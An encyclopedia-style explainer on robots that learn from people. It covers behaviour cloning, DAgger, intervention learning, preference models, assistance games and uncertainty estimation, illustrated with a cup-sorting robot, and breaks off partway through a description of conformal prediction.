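# Robots that take part in their own alignment: asking for help, reporting uncertainty and sharing control while they learn

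## The basic ideas of robots that learn from people

Robot learning from people is a branch of robotics in which a machine learns a task from human examples and judgements, so engineers do not have to write a rule for every case. It matters most in homes, because households differ and a manufacturer cannot know in advance where each family keeps its plates. The field overlaps with the study of alignment, which for a robot means behaving as the people it serves intend, even when they have not said what they want. In most systems, the person supplies data and the robot fits it. In a smaller line of research, called collaborative robot learning, the robot also takes on some of the teacher's work by estimating how unsure it is, reporting this, asking for help and sharing control while it learns.

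### A robot that puts away cups

A robot arm on a wheeled base empties a drying rack into a kitchen cupboard. Its owner has told it to put mugs on the lower shelf with their handles facing out, and glasses on the upper shelf. She also wants a thin porcelain cup to stand by itself, but she hasn't mentioned this because it hasn't occurred to her that anyone would put another cup on top of it. The robot has cameras, a gripper and a few dozen examples of cups going into the cupboard. It may drop a mug that it was right to pick up, or it may skillfully do something she doesn't want, such as placing the porcelain cup at the bottom of a stack.

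A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into its next action. In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, Losey writes the policy as u = π_θ(x). Here x is the state (where the arm, the cups and the person are), u is the action, and θ stands for the numbers inside the rule that change as the robot learns, usually the weights of a neural network.

Imitation learning changes θ so that the policy reproduces what a person did. Its raw material is the demonstration, a recording of a person doing the task or steering the robot through it. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, training looks for the θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

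L(θ) = Σ ‖u − π_θ(x)‖², summed over all recorded pairs (x, u)

For every recorded moment, the formula squares the difference between the person's action and the policy's action and adds the result to a total. That total includes nothing about the person's reasons. If the porcelain cup happened to come off the rack last in every recording, "give the porcelain cup its own space" and "give the last cup its own space" fit the data equally well.

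Demonstrations often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot with a joystick or another controller while the robot records its movements. A robot arm has more joints than a joystick has directions, so some systems learn to translate joystick inputs into joint movements. In Losey's example, a user presses right on the joystick and the arm's joints move together to pull open a drawer.

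People can also teach by comparing. The robot shows the owner two ways of bringing a mug to the shelf, one quick and close to the window, one slow and wide of it, and she picks the better. Her answer is a preference label. From many such labels the robot can fit a reward model, a function that gives any stretch of behaviour a score R. A common choice sets the probability that she prefers behaviour A to behaviour B at

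P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The reward model only scores behaviour, so the robot still has to find a policy that scores well.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations or wishes a robot meets in use and those in its training data, such as demonstrations and labels. It occurs, for example, when the owner moves to a house with deeper shelves or decides that she wants the mugs on top after all. Losey analyses a version of the problem, covariate shift, that can arise within a single movement. The arm reaches a position slightly off the recorded ones, the policy's action there is slightly wrong, and the error carries the arm further off. If the gap grows at each step, the arm ends up where no example is useful.

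### The teacher's side of alignment

The formulas in these methods leave out part of the owner's work. She has to notice that the porcelain cup is at risk, work out what the robot has misunderstood, and give an example that corrects it. In *Collaborative Active Learning for Robots*, Zhao (2026) describes teaching a robot today as trial and error in which the human has to diagnose what went wrong.

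Michelle Zhao's *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment* (2026), a doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from the complaint that current methods require a person to supervise constantly, keep giving feedback and, more fundamentally, understand perfectly where the robot is misaligned. Even if the robot ends up with a flawless model of what the person wanted, the teaching may have been demanding or confusing. Zhao concludes that alignment is the problem of both learning the correct behaviour and supporting people while they teach, and that the robot should take an active part in solving it.

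Her earlier thesis proposal, on the website of the CMU Robotics Institute, distinguished task alignment, in which the robot understands and acts on the person's goals, from interaction alignment, in which it communicates and seeks feedback in the way the person prefers. A measure of task alignment alone would rate two robots the same if they arranged an owner's cupboards identically, even if one needed forty corrections from an owner who was afraid to leave the room and the other needed only to ask five questions over breakfast.

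The claim that a teacher's effort matters in its own right is a value judgement, and it would stand even if a robot that asks questions learned no better than a silent one. Experiments can test the other claim, that people cannot reliably tell what a robot has misunderstood. Questions and explanations also take effort, so a robot that communicates more may just be more tiresome. Losey reports a game-theoretic analysis by his group in which communication was not worthwhile when the possible gain in performance was negligible, or when the person struggled to understand what the robot was communicating.

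Zhao names five activities through which a robot can take part in its own alignment. In the kitchen they might look like this:

- Introspection is the robot's assessment of its own knowledge and ability, and the word implies nothing about consciousness. Before reaching for the porcelain cup, the robot checks its examples and finds none with a wall so thin.
- Communication passes on to the person what the robot can do and where it is in doubt. The robot reports that it can lift the cup but does not know where the cup belongs.
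- Uncertainty estimation puts a number or a range on the doubt. The robot gives the lower shelf a probability of 55% and the upper shelf 45%.
- Sharing control lets person and robot both influence the movement, at once or in turns. The robot carries the cup to the cupboard, and the owner steers it over the last few centimetres.
- Interaction planning settles when and how to involve the person over the course of the work. The robot puts away the six mugs it is sure about and keeps its question until the owner is off the phone.

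### Early robots that asked

Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, trace the idea of machines that ask for help to a 1996 framework in which a software agent requested advice whenever all its possible actions looked about equally good. They also discuss a 2007 robot system that showed how certain it was and left the teacher to decide whether to respond. In their own method, confidence-based autonomy, the robot itself decides when to stop and ask.

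At each step, the robot's policy returns an action and a confidence score, and the robot acts alone only if the situation passes two tests. The situation's distance from the nearest known example must be below a limit, which Chernova and Veloso set at three times the average distance between neighbouring examples. The confidence score must also exceed a threshold, which they set at the policy's average confidence when it made mistakes on examples held back from training. If either test fails, the robot pauses and waits for the teacher. A cup unlike any the robot has handled would fail the distance test, while a familiar kind of cup that the owner has put sometimes on one shelf and sometimes on the other would fail the confidence test.

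The teacher can also step in when she sees the robot make a mistake. She supplies the action the robot should have taken, and the robot links it to the earlier moment when it chose wrongly.

Chernova and Veloso tried this on a simulated highway, where a car driving at a fixed 60 miles per hour had to weave through slower traffic. The car could stay in its lane, move left or move right. They counted each single situation, paired with the right action for it, as one "demonstration", so the totals look large. Every run began with the same 300 examples.

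| How the examples came about | Examples used | Share of the final test spent in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher anticipates what the robot needs | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Robot asks, one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Robot asks, several thresholds fitted to the data | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher only corrects mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Robot asks (fitted thresholds) and teacher corrects | 703 | 0% |

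With fitted thresholds, letting the robot choose its own examples cut the total by more than half compared with letting the teacher choose them. Some collisions remained, mostly because the robot merged too close to another car. By then it was confident when it made these errors and had stopped asking. A robot that asks only when it is unsure won't ask about a mistake it is sure of, so a person has to notice the mistake and object. The porcelain cup at the bottom of the stack may be such a case.

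Corrections alone needed fewer examples than the combined method, but they demanded the teacher's full attention, and Chernova and Veloso had to slow the simulation down so that she could keep up. The car also collided 278 times during training, compared with 188 times with the combined method. For a robot working among breakable things, avoiding those extra collisions could well be worth 150 more answers. However, the comparison used only one teacher, who was one of the two authors.

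In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) asked 24 people who had not built the system to teach simple concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot, by arranging paper shapes on a table. For example, a "house" was a pink triangle above a square of any colour. Each participant taught Simon in four modes. In one, Simon asked no questions. In the others, it asked a question after every example, only when the teacher's examples were no longer adding much, or only when the teacher invited one.

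When Simon was silent, six of the 24 participants taught it exactly the right concept, and on average people overestimated how well it had learned. Results were better in all three questioning modes, with no significant difference between them. This is direct evidence for the empirical half of Zhao's argument. People lost track of what they had covered in a world of 552 possible arrangements, and a kitchen has far more. The size of the effect is less certain because everyone taught the silent robot first and each mode came with its own concept, so practice and the difficulty of the concept may explain part of the gap.

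Participants felt least in control when the robot, Simon, asked a question after every example. When they had to choose between the two modes in which it asked less often, two thirds preferred the one where it waited for an invitation. The questions did not save time, because people went on teaching after Simon had already learned the concept.

Some participants also left questions unanswered, especially ones Simon didn't need to ask. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, therefore looked at what people ask when they are the learners. Twelve volunteers watched videos of unfamiliar tasks and then questioned the experimenter. Of their questions, 82% were about a feature of the task, such as whether a colour mattered, and very few were requests for another demonstration. A robot that followed their example would ask the owner whether it matters which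 way the handles point.

### From lane changes to neural networks

Confidence-based autonomy used a policy that chose from a few actions and came with a confidence score. A modern policy is typically a large neural network that outputs continuous movements for a whole arm, and its designers may have no reliable confidence score to use. In *Towards Proactive Robot Learners that Ask for Help*, a 2024 research statement, Zhao takes up the older idea for such policies. She writes that robots should "know when they don't know" and carry some of the burden of preventing their own errors. One of her examples is a tidying robot that should arrange a person's belongings the way that person likes.

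A common way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to train several copies and measure how much they disagree. Zhao argues that this estimate reflects the training data and can quickly become unreliable when the surroundings or the person's wishes change. She proposes to keep adjusting it with the feedback people give during use. Her method relies on conformal prediction, which uses past errors to build a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. If the owner starts correcting the robot more often, its estimated uncertainty increases and it asks for help more often.

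Even when a robot estimates its uncertainty well, people may not know how uncertain it is. Zhao notes that participants in one of her earlier studies still did not understand the robot's uncertainty. She adds in her dissertation that a robot's uncertainty only partly matches people's judgement of when to intervene.

Robots in late 2026 are physically capable enough for these problems to matter outside the laboratory. In a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models sorted car parts with 96% success, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), though DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. Household objects are harder. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model succeeded 75% of the time at taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table, up from 29% for its predecessor.

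Neither figure measures whether the owner wanted the cup on the table. To find out with her help, the robot must first measure how unsure it is about its next action. It must then work out why it is unsure, so that it knows whether it needs an answer about an unclear instruction or a demonstration of a missing skill. Next it must decide whether to interrupt her and, if so, choose a request that is worth her time. She needs an explanation she can act on, and a way to take over the arm and hand it back. Finally, someone has to test whether she got the cupboard she wanted with less trouble than a silent robot would have given her.

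## How taking part differs from learning passively

Recordings of the owner at her cupboard contain only the situations she got into herself, which seldom include those a clumsy robot gets into. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lee, 2017) contrasts such passive learning with two-way teaching, in which the robot gives the teacher feedback that helps reduce its uncertainty. The table compares the two common kinds of passive data with collaborative learning.

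| | Passive demonstrations | Passive preference labels | Collaborative learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the situations to label? | The person, by what she happens to do | Whoever put together the pairs of behaviours | Person and robot, through her interventions and its movements and questions |
| Who must notice the error? | The person | The person, and only if a pair contains it | Either: the robot when it is in doubt, the person when it is confidently wrong |
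| What does the person's silence mean? | Nothing | Nothing; an unanswered pair drops out | In some methods, that the behaviour was good enough |
| Can the robot act to learn more? | No | No | Yes, by asking, or by trying something while she watches |

Many methods sit somewhere between these columns.

### Small errors that add up

In behaviour cloning, covariate shift lets one small error lead to a larger one. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast this compounding error can grow in the worst case. Their bound is

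J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the total expected cost of a task with T steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The teacher's policy is π*, and the robot's is π. The error rate ε is the chance that the robot would choose a different action from the teacher, averaged over the situations the teacher visits.

With an error rate of 0.01 and a task of 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 100² × 0.01 = 100, the maximum for 100 steps. A policy that agrees with the teacher 99% of the time therefore has no guarantee. The extreme case arises when all the disagreement falls on the first step. When tested on the recordings, a robot that always grips the mug by the wrong side gets only one step in 100 wrong, but when it does the task itself, it may never see a familiar situation again after that step. If the 1% risk were instead spread evenly across the steps, the robot would spend an average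 of about 37 of the 100 steps in error if it never recovered from its first mistake, and one if it always recovered at once.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed to train the robot on the situations it gets into itself. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works like this:

1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the robot trains a first policy on the recordings.
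2. The robot runs that policy and records every situation it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The teacher gives the action she would have taken in each of these situations.
4. The robot adds her answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

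Early policies make many mistakes and may lead the robot into situations that a better policy would never reach. The teacher can therefore control a fraction of the steps while the robot gathers data, as long as that fraction shrinks towards zero over the rounds.

For DAgger, the extra cost is at most about uTε, plus a constant that does not grow with the length of the task, T. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations collected during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. With u = 1, the same error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps gives an extra cost of at most about 1, plus the constant.

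This guarantee requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the training loss to have a mathematical property (strong convexity) that neural networks generally lack. The size of u depends on the task. If the robot sets a mug down crooked, the teacher can straighten it in a step or two, so u is small. If it drops the porcelain cup, nobody can repair the damage, so u may be as large as the number of steps in the task, which would bring the bound back to 100.

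Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game on a track that floats in space. A person steered the kart, and a simple linear controller learned from the game's images. When the controller learned only from demonstrations, extra laps did not help it stay on the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and taught it little about recovering from mistakes. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off.

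They saw the same gap in Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. This teacher always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator had no example of what to do when right up against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies also got stuck in the early rounds, but each time the teacher provided an example of how to get free.

A fall in a game can be undone with a reset, but a robot that learned to handle porcelain with DAgger would have to mishandle some first. It also would not know that it needed help, because DAgger requires an answer for every situation, whether or not the robot is uncertain.

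### Learning from what a person lets pass

Answering for every situation is hard work for the teacher, and her answers do not steer the robot while she gives them. Zhao's ConformalDAgger reduces the work by requesting answers only when the robot's estimated uncertainty is high. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) let the person decide when to step in. She watches the robot, takes over when its behaviour is no longer good enough, brings it back to a good state and returns control. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), uses both when she steps in and when she does not as evidence.

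EIL learns a value function Q(s, a), which scores action a in situation s. The score is a cost, so the robot picks the action with the lowest Q. The person's behaviour places three kinds of constraint on it, relative to a fixed limit B:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the robot's actions while she lets it carry on
- Q(s, a) > B for the robot's last few actions before she takes over
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for each action a that she takes while in control, compared with every alternative a′

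Training minimizes the weighted sum of the amounts by which the scores break these constraints. With B = 0, an action she let pass adds a penalty of 0.4 if its score is 0.4, and none if its score is −0.4.

Suppose the owner watches the arm carry the porcelain cup towards a stack, and grabs the joystick when the two are almost touching. The robot marks most of the journey as good enough and the final approach as bad, and learns to copy how she steered the cup to an empty spot. A robot that kept only her steering would learn to rescue the cup, but not to stay away from the stack. Spencer and colleagues gave a counterexample in which a policy copies the teacher's recoveries perfectly but is still arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. They also proved that the timing of interventions alone can be enough to learn near-optimal "good enough" behaviour, so even an emergency stop button can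 provide useful training data.

They tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. EIL treated the last 15 steps before each intervention, about three metres of planned driving, as bad. The results below are for a sharp right turn with a human expert. The two middle columns show how many steps each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, and jerkiness refers to the steering after 24 rounds.

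| Method | Steps controlled by the expert | Steps in total | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | More than 1,680 (never succeeded) | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Learning from corrections only (HG-DAgger) | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Both intervention methods learned a turn that behaviour cloning did not. EIL, which also learned from the periods when the expert did not intervene, needed more of her time and twice as many steps in total as the method that learned only from her corrections. But EIL drove more smoothly, with 38% less jerkiness. Corrections are mostly abrupt swerves, so a car that learns only from them tends to weave.

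In simulation, EIL beat all the alternatives on both counts of steps. However, the simulated expert was a program that intervened whenever a cost score crossed a fixed threshold, which is the kind of teacher EIL assumes. Changing this threshold showed that an expert who stepped in very early kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, while one who hardly ever stepped in gave it too little to learn from.

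People are less consistent than a threshold. In *Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) also tested an expert program that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. EIL learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, as did the method that used only corrections. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained mobile robots from live interventions and demonstrations, without a reward function or any earlier training.

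A person's silence is evidence that a movement is good enough only if they are watching it. If the owner is on the phone while the robot puts the porcelain cup on the stack, EIL will record the whole movement as good enough.

### Which comparison to show

Preference labels avoid some of this trouble because the person judges finished behaviour and does not have to catch a mistake as it happens. The formula already given for the probability that she prefers behaviour A to behaviour B is called the Bradley–Terry model, and it can also be written as

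P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to every behaviour's score changes nothing. Training fits the scores by minimising the sum of −ln P(chosen over rejected) over all her answers. If A scores two points higher than B, her answer adds 0.13 to this sum when she picks A and 2.13 when she picks B, and picking B changes the scores much more.

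*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a system that produces new behaviour, collects preferences and fits the reward at the same time. What the robot learns depends heavily on which pairs of segments people compare. If no segment includes the porcelain cup, the robot can't learn anything about it from their answers. A collaborative robot can choose the pair it would learn most from, which it can't do when the set of pairs is fixed.

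A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the robot has reduced the owner's wishes to four either-or matters: mugs high or low, handles in or out, glasses stacked or separate, and the porcelain cup alone or not. This makes 2⁴ = 16 possible preferences. Let them be equally likely, and let her answers be free of noise. The robot then starts with log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty, and the information it can expect from a yes-or-no question is

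I = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the probability that she answers yes.

The robot could show her two cupboards that differ only in the direction of the handles. Eight of the 16 possible preferences favour each cupboard, so p = 1/2 and the answer yields 1 bit. Or it could show her one complete arrangement and ask whether it is exactly what she wants. The answer is no for 15 of the preferences and yes for one, so the expected yield is only about 0.34 bits. Four questions like the one about handles are always enough to identify her preference. Asking about complete arrangements one at a time takes between one and 15 questions, or 8.4 on average.

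Real answers are noisier. If she picked the arrangement she likes better only 88% of the time, an evenly split question would yield about 0.47 bits instead of 1, and no number of answers would make the robot completely certain. The robot also made the list of 16 itself. If it had left out the porcelain cup, three perfect answers would settle everything on the list, but the robot would still put another cup on top of the porcelain one. A robot can also choose between kinds of question, but none will help with a possibility it has not considered unless the question lets the person bring it up.

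### Assistance games

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may do the task differently. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) gives an example in which a teacher wants a blue block next to a green one. If she moves the blue block to the green one, it also ends up near a red block, and a learner can't tell which neighbour mattered. If she instead moves the green block to the blue one, away from the red, the learner can tell that she wanted blue and green together.

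Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, normally assumes that the person is just doing the task as well as she can. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this rules out a lot of useful teaching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently does not stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is. They proposed to treat person and robot as two players in one cooperative game, now often called an assistance game:

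M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, and A^H and A^R are the actions available to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state. Θ is the set of possible preferences, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward for a state and a pair of actions if the human's preference is θ. P₀ gives the starting probabilities of states and preferences, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows θ.

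The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a separate rule requiring them to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated this with an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Say θ = 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own turn is worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's, so the best demonstration of a task is not always the best way to teach it. In total,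 two staples lead to 92(1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better whenever θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, it is better than two paperclips whenever θ is below 51/92, or about 0.55.

They also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot did better when a program had designed the demonstrations to be informative. No people took part, so the experiment does not show whether people teach this way.

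Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. In the paper's larger games, the simulated human taught the robot, which interpreted her actions as teaching, and she got more of what she wanted.

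### A limit on what a watching robot can infer

*One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, proves that there is a hard limit on what a robot can infer if it treats the person as acting alone, however rational that person is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) illustrates the limit with building blocks.

Two blocks are stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The target is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the wide shape and puts her block at the side. This is the only correct move for the wide shape but one of two equally good moves for the tall shape.

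In general, let the person's true goal have k best actions, all of which are also among the m best actions for a rival goal. A perfectly rational person who acts as if alone picks each of her best actions equally often. The robot therefore expects the observed action with probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the rival. If b is the probability it gave the true goal beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

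mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

This is always below 1 when the robot starts with any doubt. With k = 1 and m = 2, it becomes 2b/(1 + b). If b starts at 0.2, it rises only to 0.33, so the robot still gives the tall shape the higher probability and puts its block on top. If the person had put her block on top, the robot would have put its block at the side. Whenever b starts below one third, the robot completes the tall shape wherever she puts her block.

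To get past the limit, the robot imagines a person who plans for its reaction. She knows that the robot will respond to her move, usually but not always with the action that looks better to it. Each correct block scores +1 and each wrong block −1. For b = 0.2 and a moderately erratic robot, the formulas of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give her these expected scores:

| Shape she wants | She puts her block at the side | She puts her block on top |
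|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the tall shape does better by starting on top, because that move fits no other goal and leaves the robot less likely to slip. If she plans this way, she puts her block at the side only when she wants the wide shape. A robot that expects such planning can infer the wide shape from a side move, and the probability it assigns to that shape approaches 1 as she becomes perfectly rational.

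The proof that this strategy is the best possible applies only under certain conditions. The robot must have a list of goals that includes the true one, and it must see the person's move before making its own. Each goal must have actions that someone planning her moves would use only for that goal, and using them must not put her at a disadvantage. She must also know what the robot currently believes. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work on assistance games for often assuming that people have this knowledge and are perfectly rational.

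The limit also applies only to a single observed action. If a passive robot watched three separate people who all wanted the same shape put their blocks at the side, the same formula would take it from 0.2 to 0.33, 0.5 and then 0.67. More recordings would bring it close to certainty, unless two goals have exactly the same best actions, in which case watching never helps. The result therefore matters most when a robot has to get a new person's wishes right immediately.

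A robot that treats every action as a message can also infer more than the person meant. If someone who wants the tall shape puts a block at the side without much thought, this robot would build the wide shape, while the simpler robot would build the tall one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that others have raised this kind of concern, but answer that their robot is still more responsive to what the person does, which gives her more control if she knows how it interprets her moves. They tested the method only in computations on the block example, so it is unknown how often people would discover this for themselves.

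### The case for passive data

Passive data still has practical advantages. It is easy to collect in bulk because many people can record demonstrations at once. Engineers can also reuse the recordings for later robots. Data from DAgger depends more on the policy that was running when it was collected. In the Mario experiment, many of the early examples may have shown Mario stuck in the same place.

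A robot trained on recordings also does not need anyone present once it is in use. Learning from interventions requires a person to stay alert throughout. Spencer and colleagues called their method natural and easy on the teacher, but they had not yet measured how tiring this is.

A robot that chooses its own questions can skew the data it learns from. If it asks mostly about whatever puzzles it, it will collect many answers about odd cups and few about ordinary mugs, and if it then treats those answers as a fair sample of the kitchen, it will get the proportions wrong. It will also collect no answers about things it is sure of but has wrong. Recordings that a robot learns from passively have their own gaps and biases, but these don't depend on what the robot is sure or unsure about.

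Compounding error is also often milder than the worst case. Ross and colleagues applied DAgger to reading handwritten words letter by letter, where each guess is only a small part of the input for the next. Plain imitation got 83.6% of the letters right and DAgger got 85.5%, a much smaller difference than in the games.

A robot can combine passive learning with taking part. DAgger usually begins with ordinary demonstrations, and the small car had one full example before its first intervention. A household robot could learn to handle most cups from recordings made in many kitchens and ask its owner only about the porcelain one, provided it can recognize which cups the recordings do not cover.

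## Measuring how unsure the robot is about its next action

A trained policy returns an action for every camera image, even an image unlike any in its training data. The action alone does not show whether many training recordings support it or none do, so engineers add a second calculation that estimates how far the action may be from the one the robot's owner would have chosen.

This uncertainty has two sources. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) separates them by considering all the policies that plausibly fit the training data and splitting the variance of their actions into two parts:

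total variance = average of each policy's own variance + variance of the policies' average actions

A robot's uncertainty about its next action has two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that more data would not remove, such as the different ways people pick up a mug. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the data and shrinks as the robot gets more relevant demonstrations.

Suppose people sometimes grasp a mug 4 cm to the left of its centre and sometimes 4 cm to the right, and both grasps work. If every plausible policy goes left half the time and right half the time, each has an average of 0 and a variance of 16 cm². All the uncertainty is aleatoric because the averages agree. If half the policies always go left and the other half always go right, each policy has a variance of 0 but the averages have a variance of 16 cm², so all the uncertainty is epistemic. A robot that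 measured only the total variance would get 16 cm² in both cases, although more data would reduce the uncertainty only in the second.

### Disagreement, dropout and repeated samples

Engineers usually measure epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble, which is several copies of the policy with different random starting weights, and checking how much the copies disagree. EnsembleDAgger, a variant of DAgger, uses this disagreement and a classifier that predicts when the robot's action would differ from the teacher's to decide when the teacher should take over.

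Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. If the random switching continues while the robot is in use, the same image produces a slightly different action on each pass, and the spread of these actions is the uncertainty estimate.

A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement over a series of steps, so a different random start can lead to a different movement. The robot can sample several movements for the same image and measure their spread. This takes little compute, but all the samples come from the same weights, so their spread mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025) notes that standard diffusion models generally give no access to epistemic uncertainty.

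A wide spread in the predicted actions can therefore be a false alarm. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) point out in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* that even copies of a policy can disagree strongly where training data is plentiful, because several actions are valid. For example, if one copy reaches for the left side of a mug and another for the right, the robot interrupts its owner to ask for help even though either grasp would work.

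Variance can also be the same whether the predicted actions spread over one wide range or form two narrow clusters. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the speeds predicted by an ensemble of driving models sometimes fell into several clusters, and suggested measures such as entropy that can take this clustering into account.

The opposite failure, in which the copies agree but are wrong, is more dangerous because the robot does not ask for help. Say the owner decides that mugs now belong on the upper shelf. Every copy of the policy learned from the same recordings, in which mugs went on the lower shelf, so the copies agree almost perfectly and are all wrong. Copies can also agree too much in unfamiliar situations. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) note in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*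 that the members of an ensemble often converge to similar functions, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the data supports them.

### Estimates from a single policy

Ensembles also take a lot of computation, because several copies of the policy have to be trained and run. Many current robots use a vision-language-action policy, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, so each extra copy adds a lot. Two methods from late 2026 need only one copy.

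Keller and colleagues measure how close the present situation is to the training data. They store the network's internal representation of the training observations and compare each new observation with them. With a single stored example, and leaving out a small correction term, their score reduces to

u = 1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the new representation and the stored one, and ℓ sets how quickly familiarity fades. The score is 0 for an exact match, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. It ignores how many ways there are to grasp the mug, because it uses only what the robot observes and not what people did.

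In simulated household tasks, this score worked about as well as the disagreement within a two-policy ensemble for ranking tasks by failure rate and choosing new demonstrations. The robot could also compute it up to 50 times faster. Separate scores for the cameras, the instruction and the arm's position could indicate which input was unfamiliar. However, Keller and colleagues found that the benchmark mainly measures how well a score identifies tasks that the training data covers well, and is a weak test of how well it identifies the difficult moments within one task. An unfamiliar situation is also not always difficult, since a mug in a new colour may be as easy to lift as the old ones.

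*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the action would change if the network had slightly different weights that fit the training data about as well. The Method is for policies that use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network outputs a velocity and the policy moves from random noise to an action in T small steps. An earlier method, BayesDiff, produces far too small an estimate because it treats the uncertainty in the weights as independent at every step.

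To see why in a simplified case, suppose different weights would change the velocity by about 1 unit, and the policy takes 100 steps of length 1/100. One set of weights changes every step in the same way, so the action moves by 100 × 1/100 = 1 and the variance is 1. If the method treats these changes as independent, they mostly cancel, and the variance is only 100 × (1/100)² = 0.01. Taking more steps then makes the action more accurate but pushes the reported uncertainty towards zero. In a small two-dimensional test with 100 steps, BayesDiff returned 1/46 of the reference variance, while the corrected method came within 1% of it.

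All of these estimates depend on the training data and on what the robot observes now. If the owner has changed her mind about the shelf, the robot may still see the same mug and cupboard and receive the same instruction. No calculation on those inputs can detect the change, so the robot has to learn about it from her.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works from the robot's past errors instead. The policy can be of any kind, and its own confidence scores do not have to be accurate. The basic version has four steps:

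1. Engineers choose a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a possible answer fits the robot's prediction. For a cup's position on the shelf, it could be the distance between where the robot would put the cup and where the owner puts it.
2. They collect calibration data, meaning n cases that played no part in training and for which they know the owner's answer, and compute the score for each.
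3. They choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in place k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the quantile, q.
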